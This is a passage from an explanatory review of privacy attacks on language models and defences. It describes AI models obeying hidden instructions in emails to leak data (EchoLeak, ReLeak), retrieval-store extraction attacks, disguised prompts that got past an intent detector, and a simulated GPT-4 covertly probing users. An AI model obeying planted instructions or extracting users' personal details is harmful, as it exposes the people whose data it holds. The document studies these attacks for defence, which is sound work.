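Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* that anyone who uses such an attack to accuse a developer must show how rarely it raises false alarms. This would require knowing how the model would have behaved if it had not been trained on the disputed text, and outsiders cannot retrain a model like ChatGPT to find out. Testing the attack on documents written after the model was trained does not solve the problem, because newer documents differ from older ones in other ways.

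Extracting a long passage from a model can also be evidence that the passage was in its training data. Another kind of evidence is a canary, a random string planted in a text before publication. For example, a news publisher could add a random nine-digit number to an article and later check how probable the model finds it. If the model was not trained on the article, the chance that it ranks that number first among the billion possible numbers is at most one in a billion. Canaries cannot help people whose records contained none when the developer collected them.

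The argument about proof is convincing for court cases, but it offers patients little protection, because an insurer that wants to avoid expensive customers may act on a suspicion that is right 79% of the time, or even less often. A company also cannot use a failed attack to show that a person's record was absent from the training data, since even the nearly ideal attack on OLMo 2 missed about 96% of the members at the strict threshold.

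### Fine-tuned models

Attacks work much better on fine-tuning data, which Du and colleagues attribute to the same small datasets and repeated training that encourage memorization. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, tested a new attack on GPT-2 after fine-tuning it on Wikipedia text. The attack identified 66.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, with an AUC of 0.98, while the best earlier attack identified 17.5%. It uses the tokens that the model predicts wrongly. If the model was trained on the text, it still gives the correct token an unusually high probability. The attack takes little compute because it requires no extra training and only two passes through a model for each text.

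GPT-2 is old and small, but newer models also leak in this way. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports results for Meta's Llama 3.2 3B after fine-tuning on medical data. On one medical dataset, an attack that used only the average log-probability identified 25.6% of the fine-tuning records at a 1% false positive rate when the fine-tuning started from the base model, and 26.6% when it started from Meta's assistant version, which had already gone through post-training. A classifier given only the words of the texts did little better than guessing, so differences in vocabulary probably do not explain the result.

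The risk varies with the data. On a second healthcare dataset, the same attack identified only 2.8% and 4.2% of members. A clinic could not assume that its own notes would carry the same risk as either dataset, so it would have to test its own model.

Du and colleagues cite work showing that attackers can also detect the human preference data used in post-training methods such as DPO, so the stage that teaches a model to refuse can create a new membership leak. They note that fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights, appears to leak less than ordinary fine-tuning, but stronger attacks may overcome this. Differential privacy, by contrast, limits how well any membership attack can do. Attackers can also test whether a document is in a store that a model searches, and this attack does not depend on training.

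### Hiding the probabilities

A company can make membership inference harder by returning only text, without the token probabilities that are an attacker's most direct source of evidence. But an attacker can still estimate those probabilities by sampling. If a model continues a passage with the correct next word in 60 of 100 tries, that word's probability is probably around 60%.

Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, built an attack based on this principle. It gives the model the true beginning of a text, samples the next word several times, then moves forward one word and repeats. Samples close in meaning to the correct word also count toward the score. On OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, the attack had an AUC of 0.937 when it could read token probabilities and 0.853 using text alone, so hiding the probabilities only partly reduced its success.

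These scores probably overstate the danger, because the test used Wikipedia material from 2015 and 2016 as members and material from 2025 as non-members, the same kind of split that discredited earlier benchmarks. The comparison between the two scores is more informative than either score alone. Hiding the probabilities also makes the attack require more sampling. The attack scores every word in two contexts, so at the ten samples per word that the researchers used for commercial models, a 32-word text requires about 600 samples.

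In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) gave a model the start of a document, collected several continuations and measured how much wording these shared with the original. On several benchmarks, this simpler method matched or beat attacks that read probabilities. It worked less well on GPT-4o than on older OpenAI models, which the researchers take as a sign of improving privacy protection, although in some of their tests the documents in the training data also differed by date from those outside it.

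A refusal could block attacks that rely only on the model's text replies, but these attacks just ask the model to continue an ordinary passage, sometimes by a single word. To stop them, the model would have to refuse many harmless requests, and anyone with the weights could still read the probabilities directly.

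## Leaks from documents a model retrieves while answering

Extraction and membership inference exploit traces that training left in a model's weights. Many companies avoid that risk by not training on their private documents. Instead, they keep documents such as contracts, hospital letters or employees' email in a store and use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to give the model relevant passages with each question.

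A model's weights contain nothing from the documents it retrieves unless someone has also trained it on them, so methods that reduce memorization, such as removing duplicates from the training data, do not stop those documents from leaking. A model will seldom memorize a letter that appeared once in its training data, but it can copy a rare letter in its input as easily as a famous text. RAG does make deletion simpler, because a company can delete a letter from the store and its backups without also having to remove it from the model's weights.

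A careless test can confuse leaks from a model's weights with details copied from its input. Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, tried to get three older open models to reveal contact details from the Enron emails in their training data. They connected the models to a store of Wikipedia text that contained none of those details and held 200 ten-turn conversations in each set-up. They counted a detail as a leak from the weights only if it was absent from the model's input at that point. In the main experiment, this rule excluded 29–53% of the apparent leaks, because the attacker's messages quoted real email headers.

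Retrieval reduced leaks from the weights by 74–83% when the system cleared the conversation after each turn, but by only 26–38% when it kept the full history. Random passages of the same length produced much of the same reduction, so adding text mattered more than whether the text was relevant. Khaderi and colleagues cite a larger drop found by Zeng and colleagues (2024), who asked single questions and saw the number of leaked email addresses fall from 245 to 2. A company that measured only leaks from the weights would conclude that retrieval had improved privacy, even if users could easily extract the documents in the store.

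### From question to answer

*SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reviews 72 papers on privacy in RAG and identifies five places where private text can escape. The table lists them in the order they occur in a typical system.

| Stage | What happens | How private text can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Store | The company gathers documents and splits them into passages | Someone opens poorly secured files, or staff add private documents by mistake |
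| Index | Software turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning | Someone who reaches the index reads the passages or reconstructs them from the numbers |
| Retrieval | Software turns the question into numbers and picks the closest passages | The search returns passages that the user has no right to read |
| Answer | The model writes a reply based on the question and the passages | The reply repeats or paraphrases private text |
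| Records | The system keeps questions and replies | Another user or an employee sees them later |

Refusal training can affect only the fourth stage, after the search has chosen the passages. The search usually chooses them by how close they are in meaning to the question, regardless of who may read them, so it can retrieve a confidential passage as easily as a public one unless the software also checks permissions.

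### A question about pay

Suppose an employee called Priya asks her company's assistant whether her pay is fair, and the document store it uses includes a spreadsheet of everyone's salary. In one version of the system, the software searches the whole store and puts her team's salaries in the model's input, with an instruction not to reveal what other people earn. If Priya asks what her colleague Tom earns, the model will probably decline.

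But Priya could ask for the average salary of her five-person team, and then for the average without Tom. If the answers are $52,000 and $50,000, the team earns $260,000 in total and the other four earn $200,000, so Tom earns $60,000. Neither answer includes anyone's salary, and a model could reasonably treat both as allowed. Priya could also reword her direct question until the model answered it.

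In another version, the software checks who is asking and retrieves only Priya's own row. The model can then guess Tom's salary but can't look it up, however she phrases the question. This version is less useful because it can't compare her pay with her team's unless the company adds an approved summary to the store. It also depends on correct permissions. If someone has accidentally shared the spreadsheet with all staff, the software will retrieve every row for her.

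Both versions might give the same reply to a question about Tom, so a tester who saw only the replies could not tell them apart. In the first, his salary is in the model's input and only the model's behavior protects it, while in the second, access control keeps the salary out of the input. Researchers have studied this problem less than leaks to outsiders. Bodea and colleagues found that most proposed protections for stored documents remove or mask personal details, and far fewer address employees who see documents they shouldn't.

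### How much attackers have recovered

In 2024, Zeng and colleagues described one of the early attacks on document stores. Each question had one part to steer the search toward a topic and another to make the model repeat what the search found. They used a fixed set of questions, whereas later attacks use each reply to choose the next question. RAG-Thief, for example, continues from passages it has already recovered, and Pirates of the RAG follows keywords from earlier replies.

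In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared six such attacks under the same conditions. The attacker can only send questions and read replies. It doesn't know how the system works but can guess what the store is about. The researchers tested six models in detail and eight more in a smaller experiment, using stores of scientific, medical and financial text and Enron emails. Each attack had 200 questions.

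They measured leakage as a share of the most an attacker could get, which would require every question to bring out a full set of new passages. If a system retrieved five passages per question, for example, the maximum would be 1,000. This share was close to the product of two others:

leakage ≈ share of questions that made the model leak × share of the maximum that the search retrieved

The best result came from Pirates of the RAG, which recovered 88.3% of the maximum for 200 questions against Google's Gemini 3 Flash with the Enron emails. That figure is not a share of the whole store, and more questions could recover more. Against DeepSeek-V3, the same attack recovered only 6.8%.

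DeepSeek-V3 was not generally safer, however. The table compares two other attacks on the Enron store.

| Model | Zeng and colleagues' attack: questions that caused a leak | Leakage | RAG-Thief: questions that caused a leak | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.5% | 72.3% | 61.0% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.5% | 69.5% | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.5% | 0.5% | 98.5% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 97.3% | 64.4% |

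With Zeng and colleagues' attack, the search retrieved about the same share of passages for all four models, between 85.7% and 87.4% of the maximum, but the models differed in whether they repeated them. A company that tested DeepSeek-V3 with this attack alone would have seen almost no leakage, although another attack recovered nearly two-thirds of the maximum. GPT-5.1 showed the opposite pattern.

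Better models may not leak less. Zhang and colleagues found that models that scored higher on a test of following instructions also leaked more often. The correlation was moderate (0.578) and came from a small number of models, but it makes sense because these attacks work by giving the model instructions. Systems whose answers followed the retrieved passages more closely also tended to leak more. Summarizing the passages before the model saw them reduced leakage but made the answers less faithful to the sources. People use RAG because it repeats what the documents say, so a developer can't simply train the model to stop doing that.

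Stores of images can leak too. In *Walking the Embedding Space*, Jica, Verberne and colleagues (2026) attacked systems that answer with a picture, such as a medical assistant that returns a comparable scan. They hid their instruction in the uploaded picture because filters usually inspect only text, though they did not test the attack against a particular filter. The attacker needs no access to the store, only a collection of similar images. Each query blended an image from this collection with one already recovered, which steered the search toward parts of the store it had not yet reached.

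In 2,500 queries, a system using Gemini 2.5 Flash Image retrieved 909 of 79,793 radiology images and 1,043 of 10,537 document scans. Without blending, it retrieved only 263 radiology images and 187 scans. By one measure, the system reproduced 593 of the radiology images and 566 of the scans, but this measure also matched 10–20% of unrelated pairs. A stricter measure counted 404 and 335. The test used public images in place of private ones. Even the higher counts are a small part of each collection, but a leak of 404 patients' scans would still be serious for a hospital.

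### Harmless-looking questions

The attacks in the table tell the model to repeat the retrieved text, an instruction that a model or filter can learn to recognize. An attacker can also ask ordinary questions and collect the answers. *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems via Knowledge Asymmetry Exploitation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used open-ended questions about subjects likely to be in the store, such as a medical condition, and requested some context from the retrieved material.

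Chen and colleagues put the same questions to an ordinary chatbot that had no access to the store of private documents. If a sentence in the original reply had no counterpart in the chatbot's reply, it probably came from the store rather than from general knowledge. They report that a small classifier using these similarities picked out the private sentences with a success rate of over 91% when the store covered one subject and 83% when it covered several. An outsider can therefore often tell which parts of a reply came from private documents, though these rates don't measure how much of a store an attacker could recover.

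Zhang and colleagues also retested IKEA, an attack built from natural-sounding questions. Its leakage ranged from 1.0% to 30.6% across their six main models and four stores, usually well below the best attack's. But they counted a leak only when a reply reproduced much of a passage's wording, so the measure could miss a reply that gave away a single fact in new words, even though one number would be a leak in Tom's case.

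### Instructions not to repeat sources

Developers often add a standing instruction telling the model not to quote its sources or reveal personal details. This can help keep ordinary users from receiving private details they never asked for. But the instruction is only more text in the same input as the private passages. It makes some replies less likely, much as refusal training does, but the model can still copy the passages.

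Chen and colleagues tested a more careful version. They identified which sentences in a system's replies came from the store, then wrote instructions that led the model to reason about those details and replace them with more general ones. In their case studies, this reduced the number of exposed sensitive sentences by over 65%. This is useful, but up to about a third of the sentences remained, and the researchers already knew what had leaked when they wrote the instructions.

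An instruction not to quote also does little to protect facts that are sensitive in any wording, and summarizing the retrieved passages has the same weakness. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-CT*, tested summarizing on a Llama 2 system that retrieved conversations between patients and doctors. Under Zeng and colleagues' attack, it reduced the share of questions that leaked at least one personal detail only from 75% to 52%.

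### Detecting attacks

Lyu and colleagues' own defense, RAG-CT, looks at what a question retrieves rather than how the user words it. They observed that ordinary questions tend to match several passages about equally well, while questions aimed at private details tend to match one much better than the rest. The system gives each of the top k passages a similarity score s and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

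share of passage i = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₖ)]

It then calculates the entropy of these shares, which measures how evenly they are spread, and rescales it to lie between 0 and 1. The warning score combines this with the margin, meaning the rescaled gap between the two best matches:

warning score = α × (1 − entropy) + β × margin

The weights α and β determine how much each part counts. The system refuses to answer if the warning score reaches a threshold, which Lyu and colleagues set at 0.5.

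The tests covered three models, with 100 attack questions each. Without a defense, the four attacks extracted a personal detail in 69–93% of attempts on the patient store and in every attempt on a store of Enron emails. With RAG-CT, the rate on the patient store fell to zero for the two simple attacks, including Zeng and colleagues', and to 3–8% for RAG-Thief and Pirates of the RAG. The email results were similar. No other defense in the comparison did as well across all four attacks.

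A rate of 5% still gives an attacker about an even chance of getting at least one personal detail within 14 questions, if each question succeeds or fails independently. Pirates of the RAG recovered between 50 and 67 different passages from the patient store despite the defense. The paper reports no false-alarm rate, so it is hard to know how many legitimate questions RAG-CT would block. Priya's question about her own salary and a doctor's question about a particular patient should each have one clear best match.

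None of the four attacks was designed to evade RAG-CT. RAG-Thief and Pirates of the RAG adapt to the system's replies, but neither adjusts its questions to keep the warning score low. Someone who knew how the detector worked could try questions that match several private records at once. The results are good evidence that RAG-CT works against existing attacks, but Lyu and colleagues did not test such questions, so the evidence that it would stop an attacker who adapts to it is weak.

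Zhang and colleagues did test adapted attacks, though against a different detector. They had GPT-4.1 mini judge the intent of each question before a system built on DeepSeek-V3 searched a store of financial documents. The check reduced leakage to below 1% for five attacks and to 2.0% for the sixth. They then disguised the instruction to repeat passages as part of a reasoning task. With the new wording, Zeng and colleagues' attack leaked 59.0% despite the detector, compared with 7.3% for the original wording with no detector. A second filter, which blocked replies that closely resembled the retrieved passages, reduced this to 25.9%.

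### Testing whether a store holds a document

Membership inference, which tests whether a particular record is in a dataset, also works against the document stores that models search. Suppose an employer has a copy of a letter referring a worker to a clinic, and the clinic's chatbot searches patient files. If the employer can determine that the letter is in those files, it learns that she probably became a patient.

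Chen and colleagues describe several methods from earlier work for testing whether a document is in the store. In one, the attacker blanks out some of the document's words and asks the system to fill them in. If the document is in the store, the search will probably find it and the model can copy the missing words. Otherwise, the model has to guess. In another, the attacker asks the system whether the document appears in the retrieved text. According to Jica and colleagues, Allawati and colleagues did something similar with images and also obtained the information stored alongside them.

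This differs from testing a model's training data, where a document that appears only once often leaves too faint a trace to identify. A store can return the exact text from a single copy. Chen and colleagues consider these attacks impractical for private stores because the attacker must already have an exact copy of the document. That requirement rules out most strangers, but employers, former partners and opponents in a lawsuit often have copies of sensitive documents. A request to fill in missing words also contains little that would trigger a refusal.

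### EchoLeak

In all these attacks, the attacker sends questions to the system. Prompt injection lets someone without access to the system reach private data by hiding instructions in content that another person's assistant will read.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, showed that such leaks could happen in a widely used product. Copilot can search an employee's email, files and chats. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), in *Fortune*, reported EchoLeak as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning the victim did not have to click on anything. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, discovered the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the team's own account.

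*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack in which the attacker sent the victim one email containing hidden instructions. When the victim later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. The model followed the instructions and put private information from those documents into the web address of an image. The victim's application loaded the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker. According to the paper, the attack got past several safeguards, including a filter designed to detect prompt injection, because the email read like a normal message to a person.

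Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025. In a June advisory, it rated the flaw critical and told customers they did not need to do anything, SecurityWeek reported. Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw or that any customers were affected, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent*. Victims would have been unlikely to notice an attack, because Reddy and Gujral say it would have looked like a broken link or image. Microsoft's statement is still better evidence than a lack of complaints would be, because Microsoft could check its own systems.

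### SearchLeak and ReLeak

In June 2026, after that fix, the security company Varonis described another flaw in Copilot, this time in its search for business customers. According to Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), an attacker could steal emails, meeting details, private files and one-time login codes if the victim clicked one link. The link led to a genuine Microsoft website but carried instructions for Copilot, and two ordinary web security flaws then let the attacker extract the data. The Next Web reported that Microsoft rated the flaw critical. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) noted that Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its servers and that no exploitation had been reported.

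The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Varonis found another flaw, which Microsoft patched in August. On December 3, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more zero-click attacks on Copilot, each starting with an email that the victim did not have to open. The attacks sent data out through an image address, a link to a saved file or a piece of code, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft had patched all three flaws by November 15, and the researchers knew of no exploitation.

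*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the same team, which had also found EchoLeak, as saying that "too little progress has been made". Companies that sell security products have an interest in alarming customers, and none of these flaws is known to have harmed anyone. But Microsoft confirmed and fixed them, and their recurrence over 18 months suggests that its patches closed particular routes without removing the underlying weakness.

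### Why legitimate access is the weakness

In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot responded to the victim's question by reading documents the victim was entitled to read, so a check on the victim's permissions would have approved each one. But the attacker's email could determine what happened to those documents afterward.

The second version of the pay system has the same limitation. It keeps Tom's salary from Priya, but it has to retrieve all salaries for the head of human resources, who needs them for her work. An outsider who can get hidden instructions into her inbox may be able to reach the salaries through her AI assistant. An attacker can gain more this way by targeting an employee who is allowed to read more.

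Refusal training is poorly suited to this problem because both the user's request and the answer are legitimate. The model would have to identify one sentence in its input as coming from a stranger and not follow it, but the question, the documents and the email all reach it as one sequence of tokens. Reddy and Gujral suggest marking outside content and telling the model to ignore any instructions in it. This would make attacks harder, but it still relies on the model to follow one instruction and ignore another. They also say that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of some of Copilot's work, which gives stronger protection but makes the assistant less useful.

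Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, argues that any system is open to this kind of theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to text an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. An assistant for work email needs the first two to do its job, so preventing theft depends on blocking the ways to send data out. ReLeak used three of these after Microsoft had closed the one used in EchoLeak.

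## What behavioral training can do for confidentiality

Refusal training can prevent many disclosures because most people who use a chatbot are not attacking it, though it is a weak defense against instructions hidden in an email. Suppose a service receives a million requests a month that could draw out private information, and training cuts the share that actually disclose it from 1% to 0.01%. Disclosures would fall from 10,000 a month to 100. The training still guarantees no one's confidentiality, but it prevents 9,900 disclosures a month without any change to the training data or the document store.

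Nasr and colleagues found that ordinary prompts also got GPT-3.5 to output very little memorized text. The people whose details stayed hidden benefited, whether or not refusals were the reason.

### The attacker's costs and the chance of detection

Refusals also make attacks more expensive. If each try costs c and succeeds with probability p, one success costs c/p on average. At one cent a try, lowering p from 1 in 5 to 1 in 5,000 raises the average cost from 5 cents to $50. A spammer who wants millions of phone numbers can't afford $50 for each, but a stalker who wants one number can.

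Failed tries also give the company a chance to notice the attack. Suppose that after each failed try, monitoring blocks the attacker with probability q. A try can succeed, fail and lead to a block, or fail unnoticed, in which case the attacker tries again. If the tries are independent and the attacker never gives up,

chance of success before a block = p / [p + (1 − p) × q]

| Chance that a try succeeds | Chance of a block after a failed try | Chance of success before a block |
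|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 1% | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 100% |

The first two rows are the best argument for refusal training. Monitoring that catches only one failed attempt in 100 is almost useless if the model gives in easily, but it stops most attackers if the model rarely gives in. In the third row, the attacker might be spreading requests over many accounts so that each looks ordinary. In the last row, someone runs an open model on their own computer, where no company monitors the requests.

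Developers do not expect refusals to work alone. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, tells Claude that it does not need to act as "the last line of defense", because Anthropic and its business customers can have their own safeguards.

### Inferring private facts from ordinary text

For some privacy harms, the model's behavior is one of the few things a developer can change. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Reddit user who complained about getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual maneuver.

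The model needed only the public fact that hook turns are common in Melbourne, and no stored information about the writer. Removing personal details from the training data or using differential privacy would leave that fact in place. Access control does not help either, because the attacker supplies the text.

Staab and colleagues tested how well nine models could infer personal attributes from 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. They first spent about 112 hours reading the profiles themselves and labeling eight attributes, including age, location, income and relationship status, wherever they could find evidence. GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of the 1,066 labels they were reasonably sure of, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2%. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%), with location at 86.2%. The researchers estimate that the models cost a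 hundredth as much as human readers and took 1/240 of the time.

The 85.5% measures how often GPT-4 agreed with human readers who had already found a clue, and nobody checked the labels with the people who wrote the comments. The 1,066 labels cover only about a quarter of the 4,160 possible ones (eight attributes for each of 520 people). The eight attributes also did not include health, although a model could reason about mentions of symptoms or clinic visits in the same way.

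After a commercial tool deleted the places, names, dates and numbers it detected, GPT-4 still identified the writer's location about 55% of the time, down from about 86%. The tool worked best where the writer had stated the fact outright, but it left in clues such as local slang and passing references.

Training a model to decline such requests could therefore help, but in 2023 developers had hardly tried it. Meta's Llama 2 models refused none of the requests, Anthropic's Claude models refused 2.8%, and Google's PaLM models refused 10.7%. Many of the PaLM refusals involved comments about sensitive subjects such as domestic violence, so a different safety filter may have caused them.

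Refusals would still not stop a determined profiler. An attacker could use Llama 2 70B, which anyone can download and which matched 66% of the labels, or break the task into harmless questions, such as where drivers make hook turns. But profiling 100,000 strangers requires a cheap, automatic method, and a hosted service can refuse the direct request and detect the high volume of queries.

Sometimes the company that runs the chatbot is the attacker. Staab and colleagues simulated this with 224 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4 chatted pleasantly while following a secret instruction to learn the user's location, age and sex. Another copy played the user and was told not to reveal these things. The first copy guessed them correctly 59.2% of the time. The user cannot see the secret instruction or control the company's software, so the model's refusal may be their only protection. Askell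 and colleagues write that Claude should by default not help with clearly illegal actions against users, including unauthorized data collection, whatever a business customer says.

### Contextual integrity

Whether a disclosure is wrong can depend entirely on who receives it. A doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's depression, because the patient expects this and the treatment may depend on it. Telling the patient's employer the same thing would be a serious breach.

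Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information respects privacy if it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. Judging a flow requires knowing the sender, the recipient, the person the information concerns, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared, such as in confidence. A list of forbidden topics cannot distinguish the specialist from the employer, because the topic is the same for both.

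Access control can keep an employer out of a patient's medical record, but it is less useful when an AI assistant acts for the patient. To book a specialist appointment, the assistant has to read the patient's diagnosis of depression and share it with the specialist. It may then have to ask the employer for a morning off, and that message should not mention the depression. The patient has authorized the assistant to read everything involved, so confidentiality depends on what it puts in each message. Software could require the patient to approve every message, but then the assistant would save little work.

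### Tests of judgment about sharing

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced ConfAIde, an early test of this judgment. Its four levels of difficulty range from rating how sensitive various kinds of information are to writing up a meeting for someone who should not learn one of the things discussed. In situations where people would not have revealed private information, GPT-4 revealed it 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57% of the time.

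Later tests gave models tools and tasks. AgentDAM (Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) puts agents on realistic websites and checks whether they use sensitive details that the task does not require. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude models all did at times, though less with a prompt about privacy. Zharmagambetov and colleagues argue that observing agents at work is more realistic than asking models about privacy, since a model can answer correctly and still enter unnecessary details into a form.

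MAGPIE (Juneja and colleagues, 2025) has several agents negotiate or collaborate on 200 tasks that require handling private information. Even when explicitly instructed not to share it, Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked up to 50.7% of the sensitive information and GPT-5 up to 35.1%. No attacker was involved, so the models failed at the kind of task that behavioral training is supposed to handle well.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests assistants that remember their users. Each invented user has more than 100 personal details, each necessary for some tasks and inappropriate for others. GPT-5 had wrongly revealed 0.1% of the details after one task and 9.6% after 40. Running each prompt five times raised the figure to 25.1%, because the model revealed different details on different runs. An assistant that reveals little in any one message can therefore disclose a lot about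 its user over a few months, even if nobody is trying to extract the information.

Researchers extended these tests to more kinds of agent in 2026. *CI-Work* (2026) covers agents that work with company data, *Capable but Careless* (2026) covers agents that operate a computer, and *PiSAs* (2026) covers systems that several people share. In a shared system, the agent may need one user's information to help another user who has no right to see it.

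### Training models to share appropriately

Developers can train for this judgment as well as test it. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a method that prompts the model to reason about what the setting allows before it answers, and uses reinforcement learning on artificial examples to strengthen that reasoning.

A 2025 paper on the method, *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, used only about 700 examples. Each lists details that the task needs and details that the model should keep back, and the reward is essentially

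share of needed details included − share of forbidden details included

A model scores 0 if it reveals everything (1 − 1) or nothing (0 − 0). Only a selective answer can score 1, so the training does not reward blanket refusal. In the patient example, the message to the employer should include the date of the absence and omit the diagnosis.

The paper reports that models of several sizes made far fewer inappropriate disclosures with no loss of task performance. They also improved on PrivacyLens, a separate test based on human judgments of what an assistant should share, which is encouraging because a model that had only memorized its 700 examples would not have improved on another test. But a reward that counts listed details may miss a hint, such as a message that the employee will be "seeing someone about her mood".

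Other attempts have reduced usefulness more. In *CIMemories*, models that revealed less tended to do their tasks less well, and telling them to be careful about privacy led them to share either everything or nothing. Later training can also undo the protection. Goel and colleagues found in 2026 that harmless fine-tuning, for example to make a model more helpful, can damage its judgment about privacy while its scores on standard safety tests stay high. A company that fine-tunes a model trained to protect confidential information would need to test that behavior again.

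### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish the behavior they train for. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) makes privacy a "root" rule, which neither business customers nor users can override. The model must decline requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it is online. It should give out a public official's office phone number but not their personal one. OpenAI has revised the document twice since, and its *Model Release Notes* list no change to the privacy rules in either revision.

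Another root rule covers what the model can see while it works, such as users' files and messages. When in doubt, the model should treat these as confidential unless it has permission to share them. Before it sends sensitive data to an outside tool, it should consider how sensitive the data are, whether the recipient is trustworthy, what else the tool might do and whether the user has agreed to this kind of sharing. These considerations are close to Nissenbaum's questions. In OpenAI's example, a user wants customer feedback analyzed by an outside service and summarized on a public blog. The model should offer to remove identifying details, check how the service handles data and show the user a draft.

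OpenAI also recognizes that a refusal can reveal confidential information. If a user asks whether the model's confidential instructions contain a certain word, the model should decline to answer whether or not they do. The same reasoning applies to personal data. Suppose employees ask a personnel assistant whether particular colleagues are on a list of planned layoffs, and it says "no" for those who are not but declines to answer for those who are. Anyone can then reconstruct the list from the refusals. To protect the list, the model would have to decline every time, even when the true answer would reassure someone.

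Anthropic relies more on judgment. Askell and colleagues list individual privacy among the many values Claude should weigh, along with access to information, creativity and the protection of vulnerable people. They suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best reply to all of them. If 1,000 people ask for a named private person's home address, most may want to send a card, but a few may be dangerous, and they could do severe enough harm to justify declining.

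Askell and colleagues acknowledge that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, while judgment adapts better to unforeseen situations. An outsider can therefore check fairly easily whether a model follows OpenAI's rule about phone numbers, but may struggle to decide whether Claude weighed privacy correctly.

Both companies say their models do not always behave as these documents describe. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering the whole *Model Spec*. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the replies, including its own. Guo and Wolfe caution against reading much into the absolute scores, which do not reflect how often each situation arises or how much it matters. The scores also cover every kind of rule, not just privacy.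 But the two better models still broke a rule in more than one conversation in ten, and the test used everyday requests rather than attacks.

### Refusing too much

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a test that counts only leaks, but it also fails people with good reasons to ask. OpenAI's *Model Spec* treats it as a violation for a model to refuse to give a Toronto resident the phone number of the mayor's office, or to list real estate agents in Plano, Texas, who advertise their contact details to attract customers.

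People also need help with personal data they already hold. OpenAI's example is a user who uploads an alumni directory and wants a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. The model should make the spreadsheet, because the user already has the information and reformatting it adds little risk. Similarly, if a patient asks for a summary of their own hospital letter, a model that refuses withholds help from the person whose privacy is at stake.

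A request for the user's own data is harder to judge when the user has not supplied that data. When Novak asked chatbots for his own phone number, they had no reliable way to tell him from a stranger using his name. Declining was reasonable, but it meant he could not learn from the reply what the system held about him. A service that checked his identity outside the conversation could show him his records without showing them to anyone else.

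Askell and colleagues say the risks of overcaution are "just as real" to Anthropic as the risk of harm. They do not want Claude to refuse reasonable requests because of unlikely harms, or to assume bad intent without cause. A fair privacy test would therefore pair similar requests, such as requests for a mayor's office number and for her personal number, and give credit only when the model handles both correctly. Otherwise, a developer can make a model look safer by training it to refuse reasonable requests.

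### When a lower average is enough

Some systems need no more than a low average rate of disclosure. Suppose a company's assistant searches a staff directory of job titles, office extensions and birthdays, all of which any employee can look up anyway. If the assistant occasionally mentions a birthday that a colleague would rather forget, the harm is slight. The company can estimate the total as

expected harm = number of requests × share that cause a disclosure × average harm per disclosure

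If training makes this small enough, the company has little reason to pay for anything stronger.

The estimate is reliable only if the disclosure rate is measured on requests like those the staff will really make. This approach works here because nobody has much reason to hunt for a birthday, and one disclosure does no serious or permanent damage. The company also has to be sure that outsiders cannot put text into the assistant's input, since an attacker could use prompt injection to cause disclosures that would otherwise be rare. It must also have no legal duty to ensure that each employee's details stay private, and must not have promised that they will, because a low average disclosure rate would not meet that obligation to an employee whose details were disclosed.

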